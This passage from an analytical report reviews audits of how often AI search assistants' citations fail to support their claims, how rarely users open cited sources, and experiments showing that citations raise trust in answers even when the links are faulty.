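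Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues, affecting 31% of answers. This category covered claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no direct source, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. Gemini raised the overall rate from 18% to 31%. Its own rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result. Every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster but gave no link or linked to another outlet. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that the request may have prompted this behaviour. If so, people who don't include the request would see less of it. The request wouldn't explain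 everything, since 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page.

Readers could verify Gemini's answers least often, but Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies of the four assistants, leaving aside the wording of direct quotations. The journalists found such inaccuracies in 14% of Gemini's answers and 20% of ChatGPT's, the highest rate.

Individual answers also cite sources that don't support their claims. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and linked to an irrelevant source, the Wikipedia article about Yle. Copilot stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but cited a BBC article from 2006. A reader who opened that article without looking at the date could have thought it supported the claim.

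The journalists also saw several of the faults that participants in the usability study had described. Perplexity attached 19 links to an answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text. Yle's team used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

The journalists' employers have a stake in the outcome, since the EBU is pressing AI companies for better treatment of its members' content. Hiding the assistants' names helps keep journalists from favoring one assistant over another, but not from judging all of them too harshly. However, project teams rechecked the evidence for every significant issue, and the report describes no similar search for faults the journalists had missed, so the checks were more likely to lower the count than raise it. The broadcasters also lifted any technical blocks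 on AI crawlers during the test, which gave the assistants better access to their articles than usual. The report gives no rate of agreement between journalists.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an earlier, narrower test of news citations. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, choosing excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They then asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran the 1,600 queries in February 2025 and evaluated the replies by hand.

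The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 replies. Grok 3 gave citations that led to error pages in response to 154 of its 200 prompts. These results show how poorly the tools traced passages to their origin. They don't show how often sources support the tools' ordinary answers, because a tool that fails to find a given article may still cite a page that confirms its claim.

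### Why the percentages don't compare

Venkit and colleagues explain their measures with an example that shows how much the result depends on whether one counts citations or statements. An answer has six relevant statements, seven citations and five listed sources. Four of the seven citations point to a source that supports the statement. One of the six statements has no support in any listed source. Another is supported by a listed source, but its citation points to a different page.

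The same answer has four different failure rates, depending on the measure. One of its six statements (17%) is unsupported under the *DeepTRACE* measure. Two of the six (33%) would fail under the 2023 audit's recall measure, which required each statement to be supported by the sources cited for it. Three of the seven citations (43%) are wrong. The failure rate is 100% if the whole answer is the unit, because it contains at least one fault.

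The table below sorts the main results by unit. A dash means that the audit did not report that unit.

| Audit and systems | Statements without support | Citations without support | Answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | – | 23–61% | – |
| Onweller and colleagues, three open-source models | – | 49–76% | – |
| DeepResearch Bench, as reported by Rao and colleagues | – | 6–22% | – |
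| Venkit and colleagues, ordinary search modes of Perplexity, You.com and Bing Chat | 23–47% (Perplexity and You.com) | 32–60% | – |
| Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 with web search | 59% | 69% | – |
| Venkit and colleagues, five research modes | 13–98% | 21–50% | – |
| EBU, four assistants | – | – | 15–72% with a significant sourcing issue |

It would be a mistake to read across the table and conclude that the assistants in the EBU audit, three of which had sourcing faults in a quarter of their answers or fewer, cite better or worse than a system with 30% of its citations unsupported. The share of answers with a fault depends on how many claims an answer contains. If each claim fails with probability p, independently of the others, then for an answer of n claims

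P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each statement independently has a 5% chance of failing, an answer of 10 statements has a 40% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.95^10). At the same rate, the chance is 83% for an answer of 35 statements, about the average for GPT-5 with web search. A report of 142 statements, the average for GPT-5 deep research, would almost always contain a failure. A system that writes longer answers therefore looks worse when measured by the share of answers with at least one failure, even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

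The formula also works in reverse, showing how a low failure rate per claim can produce a substantial rate per answer. Leaving out Gemini, 18% of answers in the EBU audit had a sourcing failure. If each answer made ten claims, the failure rate per claim would be only about 2%. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of the assistants' real rate, because the journalists ignored minor sourcing faults and the answers varied in length.

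Treating claims as independent is also a simplification, because many claims in the same answer tend to fail together when a search returns poor pages. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 50 claims fail in total, the failures could fill five answers or fall one each into 50 answers. The failure rate per claim is 5% in both cases, but the share of answers with at least one failed claim is 5% in the first and 50% in the second. Readers can convert between the two rates only if an audit publishes results for individual answers.

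### How automated checkers work and where they err

Venkit and colleagues needed around 80,000 judgements of support, far more than they could pay people to make, so they used an automated checker, as most recent auditors do. It splits the answer into statements, matches each one to its citations, fetches the text of the cited pages and asks a model whether that text supports the statement. Auditors use the same approach in medicine. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that a checker called SourceCheckup found answers with valid links whose sources did not fully support them, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

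The last step, judging whether the source supports the claim, can be done in different ways. ALCE, an early benchmark that *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* describes, scores citations by entailment, meaning whether the claim must be true if the cited passage is true. Newer checkers give a general-purpose language model the page, the statement and written instructions. *DeepTRACE* had its judge answer "full", "partial" or "none", then reduced the answers to yes or no. How a checker treats partial support can change the totals considerably, since many failures are claims that go slightly beyond their source.

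There is little published evidence on how well the judge agrees with people. Two annotators repeated 100 of the judgements in *DeepTRACE*, and their labels correlated with the judge's at 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. A correlation is hard to convert to an error rate, but if the labels were yes-or-no and the judge and the annotators had each marked half of the pairs as supported, they would have agreed on 81% of them. Human annotators in the 2023 audit agreed with each other about as often. But the annotators for *DeepTRACE* were professional annotators and computer science students, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judge would match a doctor or a meteorologist. The paper also lists GPT-5 as its default model for these tasks but GPT-4 as the model it compared with people, so the correlation may not apply to the judge that produced the results.

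Other benchmarks show similar results. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached about 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. They also cite *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which found that ambiguous human labels changed the ranking of fact-checking models across 14 benchmarks. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as support, which a better model can't resolve.

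A larger sample doesn't cancel out a judge's errors if they lean the same way each time. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the citations that do support their claims and wrongly accepts 20% of those that don't. If t is the true share of citations with support, then

measured share = 0.9 × t + 0.2 × (1 − t)

A system whose true share is 90% would score 83%, and one whose true share is 50% would score 55%. The judge's errors would shrink the gap from 40 points to 28 and overstate the weaker system's share. Anyone who knew both error rates could correct the scores, but neither *DeepTRACE* nor *Cited but Not Verified* reports them.

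A model used as a judge may also score text from its own model family too highly. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5 judged answers by GPT-5. GPT-5 deep research had the best citation accuracy of the six products in the table and GPT-5 with web search had the worst, so this bias can't be the main reason for the differences.

Measured accuracy also depends on how a study counts pages that its checker can't read. In *DeepTRACE*, about 15% of web addresses returned an error because the page was paywalled or unavailable, and the researchers left these out of the measures that needed the page's text. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, 15 of them unreadable, and 60 of the other 85 support their claims. Accuracy is 71% if the unreadable pages are left out and 60% if they are counted as failures. If all 15 in fact supported their claims, it would be 75%. Differences between systems can be smaller than this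 15-point range.

Venkit and colleagues reason that a reader probably couldn't open these pages either, but a subscriber could. Onweller and colleagues count a link as not working if the website blocks automated visitors, even when people can open the page. A system that cites good newspapers and journals may therefore appear to have worse links than one that cites free pages of lower quality.

Pages also change between the time a system reads them and the time a checker does. An answer that accurately reported a figure will fail if an editor has since corrected that figure, and an unsupported claim will pass if an editor has since added the missing fact. The EBU instructed its journalists to judge answers by the facts on the day the assistant generated them, which accounts for later news but not for edits to the cited page. Saving a copy of each page when the answer is generated solves that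 problem.

### Whether support has improved since 2023

None of these auditors repeated the 2023 audit with the same questions and human annotators, which would directly test whether citation support has changed. The closest comparison is *DeepTRACE*, which also covered Perplexity, YouChat and Bing Chat. In 2025, between 40% and 68% of citations in these products' ordinary search modes supported their claims, so Bing Chat and Perplexity appear to have declined from 89.5% and 72.7% in 2023.

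The measure for statements instead suggests a large improvement for YouChat. In 2023, the cited sources did not fully support 88.9% of YouChat's statements. In 2025, *DeepTRACE* reported that between 23% and 47% of statements from You.com and Perplexity were unsupported. It used an easier test, accepting support from any listed source, though its questions were harder. It also used an LLM to judge support. These changes in method could account for much of the apparent decline on the other measure and some of the apparent gain on this one.

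The BBC's data allow a closer comparison because its journalists had already evaluated the same four assistants in December 2024, about six months before the EBU's round. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that drop would run from about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10%, and the rates for ChatGPT and Perplexity also fell, to between 10% and 15%. Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

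Even this comparison isn't exact. The first round used the paid or business versions of three of the assistants, and the second used free versions. If the free versions were weaker, the real improvement was larger than measured. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-developing stories, which assistants handle badly. That would make the improvement look larger than it was. Audits also go out of date quickly. By 16 October 2025, five days before the EBU published its report, the free version of ChatGPT had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

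Newer models did not reliably do better in the 2026 audit either. Onweller and colleagues tested successive models from the same developers, using the same agent and judge throughout. The share of citations with factual support rose from 51.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% for Sonnet 4.6. It fell from 76.8% to 54.2% between the same two versions of Claude Opus, and from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 to 47.7% for GPT-5.4. The evidence of improvement is therefore strongest for how three assistants sourced news answers between late 2024 and mid-2025, and much weaker for generative search as a whole.

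## How often people open the sources

A citation that doesn't support its claim does less harm if readers open the source and notice. Researchers have measured how often this happens in three ways, and the results look contradictory unless the measures are kept separate. In surveys, people report whether they click. Interface logs record when a cursor hovers over a citation marker, which often brings up a preview with the page's title and a line or two of text. Browsing records show when someone follows a link. None of these measures shows whether the reader compared the page with the claim, so the figures for clicks are at best an upper limit on how often people check the cited page.

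### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

The best-known figure, from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, is that people clicked a link in Google's AI Overview in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. An AI Overview is the summary that Google places above many of its search results. The data come from 900 US adults on a survey panel who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced an AI Overview.

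In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) explain how the Pew team got this number. The app recorded the address of each page a panellist visited but not what was on the screen. The researchers therefore repeated the searches in April, saved up to three of the sources cited in each summary, and counted a click if one matched the address the panellist had visited next.

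This method can miss clicks. The summary for a given search changes over time, so a panellist may have followed a link that was gone by April. The researchers also counted only the first three sources, the most that a desktop page displayed without a further click. On a phone, the summary might show no sources until the user tapped "Show more". The method could also overcount, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, the researchers credited the click to the summary. These errors are unlikely to overturn the main finding. Even if the method missed three clicks out of four, people would have clicked none of the cited sources in 96% of visits.

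People also clicked the ordinary results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one), and they more often stopped browsing (26% compared with 16%). Part of the difference comes from the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Google produced a summary for 60% of queries that began with a question word but for only 8% of queries of one or two words, and someone who types the name of a website usually wants the link. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the form and length of the query and for each panellist's habits. Their estimates imply that the odds of clicking a result are 46% lower with a summary for a three-word query that isn't a question or a sentence, but only about 21% lower for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb. They warn that observational data can't show that the summaries caused the difference.

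A small industry study reports higher figures than Pew's, but it counts people rather than searches. According to Goodwin, in *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk recorded the screens of 70 US searchers, who each did eight Google searches, six with an AI Overview. A citation was clicked by 19% of phone users and 7.4% of desktop users, which matches 8 of the 42 phone users and 2 of the 27 desktop users. If each of the ten clicked once, they made 10 clicks in 414 searches with an AI Overview, or 2.4%, which is much closer to Pew's figure.

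### What people say they do

People report much higher rates in surveys. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, 54% of respondents said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. Of those, 33% said they always or often click the links in those answers, and 37% said they sometimes do. Another 28% said they rarely or never do, according to a copy of the summary posted by the Social Science Research Council.

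These answers are hard to reconcile with a click rate of 1%. If the people who said "always or often" clicked on only half of the AI answers they saw, and nobody else ever clicked, the overall rate would still be about 17%. Some of the gap could arise without anyone misreporting, because a survey counts each person once while Pew counted visits, so people who search all day and seldom click count for more in Pew's figure. People probably also overestimate how often they click, because an answer they followed up is easier to recall than the dozens they glanced at. Respondents may also feel that clicking is the responsible thing to report.

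In the UK, Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative sample for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP). *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The share was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. Respondents were predicting what they would do, which is further removed from actual behaviour than recalling what they usually do. The AOP has an interest in publicising low figures because publishers lose visits when people don't click, but even these figures are many times higher than the rate in Pew's browsing data.

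Some survey figures are low because they include people who never get news from chatbots. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* describes a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets in which only 4% said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents. If one in eight of them got news from chatbots, that 4% would be about a third of those users, the same as in the six-country survey.

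People can also intend to check a source and then not do it. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), users of ChatGPT and Google kept diaries of their information seeking. Three entries mentioned an intention to verify what the person had found, but none described doing so. Three entries are too few to show how common this is, but survey answers would not distinguish such people from those who do check.

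### Clicks from chatbots and research assistants

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) has the closest equivalent to Pew's data for ChatGPT. It uses Comscore's records of web use on US households' desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. ChatGPT users visited an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, while Google users did so after 31.1% of queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google.

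The two rates measure different behaviour. A ChatGPT session is a whole conversation, which may contain many questions, while a Google query is a single search. Google users usually have to click to get an answer, unlike ChatGPT users. Many ChatGPT sessions also involved no web search, so they had no sources to open. If a quarter of the sessions had displayed links, for example, and all the visits came from those, people would have followed a link in about 22% of them. Some of the visits also weren't attempts to check anything. ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors than Google did to online tools and developer sites, which people may simply have wanted to use.

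Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed logs from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. One of its tools writes a literature report with citations in the text. Users clicked through to at least one paper's page in only 5.5% of the reports that a language model judged high quality and 3.8% of those it judged low quality. This difference suggests that people click when an answer has interested them in a paper. If they clicked mainly out of doubt, the weaker reports should have drawn more clicks.

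The tool also lets users inspect a claim more quickly by clicking on its citation, which opens a card with excerpts from the paper that are meant to support the sentence. Users opened these cards 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first, and Haddad and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn to verify claims as they gain experience. People who disliked the tool may have left before their fourth query, which could explain part of the rise. The Ipsos survey found the opposite pattern for AI Mode, a general search product. Almost 40% of daily users said they finish their search without leaving it, compared with about a quarter of those who use it once a month.

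### Hovering, clicking and reading

In an experiment reported in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), people hovered over sources far more often than they opened them. The experiment asked 394 people in the United States to write a short essay on a disputed policy question with the help of a chat assistant that searched the web. One group saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts. Depending on the layout, participants hovered over the source cards an average of 3.8 to 26.7 times but clicked only 0.32 to 0.85 times. Most never opened a source. Clicks were rarest in the layout where hovering over a marker brought up a preview of the source, perhaps because the preview satisfied people. A preview can show that a page is on the right topic, but the audits of deep research reports found that such pages often fail to support the cited sentence.

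The second experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) required each of 372 participants to cite at least four sources in the essay, which gave them a reason to care what the sources contained. In the layout with previews, participants hovered about 23 times on average and inserted more than five citations, but opened a source only 1.2 times and spent 23 seconds in total reading. They must have left most of their cited sources unopened. Participants read most in the layout that hid the source list until they expanded it, but still averaged only 69 seconds over four or five openings, or about 15 seconds each. That may be long enough to find a date, but it is very short for judging whether a page supports a claim about gene editing or health insurance.

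Hover counts are an especially uncertain measure of reading in this experiment. Participants could cite a source by dragging its marker or card into the essay, which put the cursor on it whether or not they read the preview. The cursor can also cross a marker on its way elsewhere, and a person can read a visible source card without hovering over it.

Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't ensure that they look at the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates questions to put to nine chat assistants. They told the students to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, a task closer to a rater's than a reader's, but didn't mention references. The students opened few sources. Even ChatGPT's references, which drew the most attention, had a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students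 still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, and they may have known some of the answers, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

### Wikipedia as a baseline

Even before AI search, Wikipedia readers rarely opened cited sources. For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged reader activity on English Wikipedia for two four-week periods in 2018 and 2019, excluding editors. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). On desktop, they hovered over a footnote for more than a second in 1.4% of views. Over a month, 93% of the cited web addresses got no clicks.

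Because Wikipedia is so large, even low click rates can add up to many visits to sources. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports more than 14 million clicks in one month across more than 35 million reference links.

The table shows how much the studies differ in what they count.

| Setting | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, 2019 | page view | click on a reference | 0.29% |
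| Google AI Overviews, 2025 | visit to a results page with a summary | click on one of the first three cited sources | 1% |
| Asta's literature reports, 2025 | report | click through to a paper's page | 3.8–5.5% |
| ChatGPT on desktop, 2024–25 | session | visit to any outside website | 5.4% |
| Google AI Overviews, recorded screens | person, over six searches | click on a citation | 7.4% desktop, 19% phone |

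A typical Google summary in Pew's data was 67 words long and had its sources close by, whereas a Wikipedia reader may have to go to the end of a long article to find the link. The threefold difference in how often people open sources therefore doesn't mean that they are three times as careful with Google's summaries as with Wikipedia.

Piccardi and colleagues also looked at why people click. In long and short Wikipedia articles matched for topic and popularity, readers clicked on references in 0.68% of views of the short articles and 0.27% of views of the long ones. Comparing earlier and later versions of the same articles also showed that clicking declined once an article had grown substantially. Readers clicked on references more often in lower-quality articles, too. The researchers conclude that people turn to references mainly when the article lacks the information they want, which would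 imply that few clicks are attempts to verify a sentence.

Many people read the same Wikipedia article, so an editor who checks a reference and corrects the sentence protects every later reader. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check the source, probably nobody will.

### Why a low click rate can be reasonable

Click rates can't show that trust is misplaced, because they don't measure whether a claim was wrong or unsupported, or whether the reader relied on it. Someone who doesn't click may already know the answer and want only a reminder, may not care much whether it's right, or may disbelieve it and leave. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of users saw no need to click if they completely distrusted the source.

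Readers can also check a claim without using its citation. Many respondents in the Reuters Institute survey said they verify AI answers on topics like health and politics through traditional sources. In the study that Goodwin describes, a third of the people who left an AI Overview went to Reddit, YouTube or a forum. A second source can work better than the cited page, because it may expose a false claim that the cited page repeats.

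Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what's at stake. If p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss from relying on a wrong claim, and c is the cost of checking, then checking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose someone idly wonders when a film came out, and the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. A wrong year would cause 10 cents' worth of annoyance, and opening the source would take 50 cents' worth of time. The expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × $0.10, or half a cent, so the check isn't worth making. Even if the answer were certain to be wrong, the loss would be 10 cents, which is still less than the 50 cents' worth of time.

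Now suppose the answer tells a patient that a painkiller is safe to take with their blood thinner. The chance of error is again 5%, but a mistake could cause internal bleeding, which we can value at a loss of $20,000. The expected loss is $1,000, far more than the $5 worth of time a careful check would take. Checking would be worthwhile if the chance of error were above 1 in 4,000.

The rule is based on the assumption that a check would reveal the error. If a check would reveal it only half the time, the expected benefit is halved. The patient's expected benefit would still be $500, but it would be better to ask a pharmacist as well, since the cited page may itself be wrong.

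### How a citation can discourage checking

Readers don't know the true chance of error, so they act on their own estimate, which a citation can change. For example, a traveller reads that a museum is open on Mondays. A wasted trip would cost her $20. If the answer has no citation, she thinks there's a 10% chance that it's wrong, so her expected loss from trusting it is $2. She values the time it would take to find the museum's website at $1, so she looks it up.

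With a citation, the page is one click away and a check costs the reader only 50 cents. But the link also makes the answer look well researched, so she lowers her estimate of the chance of error to 2%. Her expected loss from not checking falls to 40 cents, which is less than the cost of checking, so she doesn't click.

Whether she is wrong to skip the check depends on how much a citation lowers the chance that the answer is wrong. If answers with citations are wrong only 2% of the time, she is right to skip it. If the chance of error is still 10%, she saves 50 cents but accepts an expected loss of $2. The audits found that how often citations support the answer varies so much between systems that a link alone is poor grounds for lowering her estimate of the error rate.

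The Ipsos survey contains a hint that people reason this way. About a third of users said they felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and Reeves's explanation is that a trusted publisher's name convinces them the answer is right. But the name shows only which publisher the system cited. A reader who trusts the BBC still has to open the article to learn whether the BBC reported what the answer attributes to it.

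### How many bad citations nobody sees

Readers who open few sources miss most unsupported citations. Suppose that 1,000 answers have one citation each, and 200 of those citations don't support their claims. If readers check one citation in ten at random, they will find about 20 of the 200 and miss about 180. If they check one in a hundred, they will find about 2 and miss about 198. This assumes they check each source properly. If they only glance at half of the pages they open, they may catch half as many.

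Readers who rarely check citations also get little warning that they should check more often. If a fifth of citations are bad, a reader who checks one in a hundred at random has an 82% chance of finding no bad citations in 100 such answers (0.998^100). For a reader who checks one in ten, the chance is 13%. The first reader may therefore come to believe that the citations are reliable.

People don't inspect at random, and they can see more bad citations by concentrating on claims that seem doubtful. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 answers look doubtful and that 125 of these have a bad citation, while the other 750 answers contain the remaining 75. If readers make 80 of their 100 inspections among the doubtful answers and 20 among the rest, they will see 40 + 2 = 42 bad citations, more than twice as many as at random. With only 10 inspections, split the same way, they will see about 4.

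This works only if doubtful-looking answers have bad citations more often than the rest. If the rate is the same, readers will again find only 20 of the 200 answers with bad citations. They may even do worse than chance, for instance if surprising claims make them suspicious but smooth, familiar ones do not. If only 25 of the 250 doubtful-looking answers had a bad citation, the same 100 inspections would find about 13 of the 200.

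## What citations do to trust in an answer

Most readers never open the pages an answer cites, so a citation affects them mainly by appearing beside the text. Researchers can measure that effect by showing some people an answer with sources and others the same answer without them. The results seem to conflict. In two experiments, people trusted answers more when they had citations, and in one of those a bad link made no detectable difference. In another, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Part of the conflict arises because some experiments measured trust, which is what people say about an answer, while others measured reliance, which is whether they adopt it.

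### The same text with and without references

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 4,927 US adults. In January 2024, Li and Aral put nine queries to Google's AI search and saved the answers. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime, and four were ordinary searches, such as "how often do adults need vaccines". That spring, each participant rated all nine answers in random order, after a warning that some of the information might be fictitious.

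The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups that saw the same text presented in different ways. The relevant comparison is between 785 people whose answers had clickable references and 814 whose answers had none. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged all five to get a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend.

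References had small effects, raising trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. The rise in trust was less than a tenth of the typical variation in trust ratings, which was about 1.2 points even after adjusting for people's backgrounds and the question. A note saying that few users, rather than many, had found the answers helpful lowered trust by 0.213 points, more than twice as much as references raised it.

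The effect is also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats all 44,343 ratings as independent even though each person gave nine. Someone who is generally trusting will rate most answers highly, so nine ratings from one person carry less information than single ratings from nine people. Li and Aral also ran a test that avoids this problem. They reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, and chance alone produced a difference as large as the observed one in 3.0% of the reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. For trust, that implies a margin of error about twice as wide as the published one, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.17. References probably did raise trust, but the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate.

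A shift this small would rarely change one person's mind about one answer, but it could matter in total because so many people see these answers. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that Google's AI Overviews expanded from 7 countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025.

The effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries, those about jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy to fight inflation. That count alone is weak evidence that references work for some subjects and not for others. With about 800 people in each group, a true effect of 0.091 would reach significance for any one query about a third of the time, so about three significant results would be expected even if references had the same small effect on every query. A separate test did suggest that the effect on trust varied between queries (p = 0.03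 after correction for multiple tests), but it found no such variation for willingness to share.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) also suggests that the type of question matters. It tested several kinds of explanation for answers that a system had written from retrieved pages. Naming the sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective. If the same is true of Google's answers, an experiment in which five of the nine queries were policy debates would understate the effect of references in ordinary factual searches.

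The inflation result is the most troubling of the three because the answer was wrong. It recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References made people trust this answer more, even though the cited article showed the mistake.

### One bad link among several

Li and Aral report in their abstract that references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". Their test was narrower than this wording suggests. It covered seven of the nine queries, leaving out inflation and vaccines because those answers already had faulty references. For each of the seven, they made a second version of the answer and changed only one link, which was broken in five answers and opened an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the reference group saw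 three of the seven answers with a bad link and four without one.

Trust was 0.021 points lower for answers with a bad link (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to +0.01), so one bad link probably removes at most about half of the average gain in trust from references. The experiment can't show what happens when every link is bad, because it was designed so that no participant saw such an answer.

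The evidence on irrelevant pages is much weaker because it comes from only two queries. The estimated difference was −0.009, with an interval from about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link could have removed the entire gain without the experiment detecting it. This matters because the audits of deep research reports found pages that didn't support the claim far more often than dead links.

It also isn't clear how many participants could have known that a link was bad. They would have had to try that link, and the researchers recorded only the total clicks on each page, including those needed to answer the rating questions. People in the reference group spent longest on their first answer, so they had the best chance of noticing a bad link there. Those who got one in that first answer trusted that answer no less than the others did (p = 0.75). Participants most likely didn't notice the bad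 links, rather than noticing them and not caring.

### Answers to people's own questions

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people in March 2024 and asked each to type ten questions of their choice into a website. GPT-4 answered, and the site cut long answers to three sentences. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

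Each participant saw zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers after the answer. Hovering over a number showed a web page's address. Some participants were given the top Google results for the text of the answer, which the paper calls valid citations. Others were given pages that the site had found for earlier participants' questions. "Valid" therefore means that a search engine ranked the page as relevant, and the paper doesn't report whether the pages supported the answers.

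| Citations shown | Ratings | Mean trust (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44, a difference that was far from statistically significant. Ding and colleagues had expected five to raise it more, and suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people. Relative to how much ratings varied, the gain was about twice as large as the one Li and Aral found, but still modest.

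Both averages in the table mix valid and random citations. Ding and colleagues separated them with a regression that also controlled for age, education, politics and other characteristics. Valid citations raised trust by 0.394 compared with no citations. Trust was 0.268 lower with random citations than with valid ones, so random citations raised it by only 0.126 compared with no citations.

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". The reported results don't establish this. A gain of 0.126 is too small to distinguish from zero with this number of ratings, even if all of them were independent. The paper directly compares random citations with none only for answers where someone had hovered over the random citations. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference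 was not significant. Even so, random citations may well have raised trust a little when nobody looked at them.

The study also does not firmly prove that valid citations work better than random ones. The printed regression, like Li and Aral's main analysis, treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people. If the true margins of error were twice as wide, as in Li and Aral's data, the gain from valid citations would still be significant, though only just (p ≈ 0.03), but the gap between valid and random citations would not be (p ≈ 0.12). The factor of two is only a guide, since participants in this study rated answers to ten questions they chose themselves, but some correction is needed.

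There is another reason to doubt that gap. The bracketed numbers looked the same in both groups, so people could tell random citations from valid ones only by hovering. They hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). If people trusted both kinds equally when they didn't hover, the entire gap must come from the answers where they did. But the hovered-over answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 of a point below the average for valid ones. Even if all 193 had random citations, they would account for less than half of the gap. The rest could be a chance difference between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones.

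Seeing a bad citation also seems to have had little lasting effect on trust. Ding and colleagues expected people who discovered a random address in a citation to trust the chatbot less in later answers, but found no significant change. They call hovering over a citation a "check", although hovering showed only the page's address.

### Sources that helped people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured reliance as well as opinions. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question, and then the participants gave their own answer. They could open Theta's sources but were told not to search the web.

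Theta was right half of the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and links once. The researchers took the links from Perplexity and found that all were real, relevant and generally accurate, so a participant who opened the sources for a wrong answer had a good chance of discovering the error.

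The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right (%) | Agreement when Theta was wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Sources only | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
| Explanation only | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
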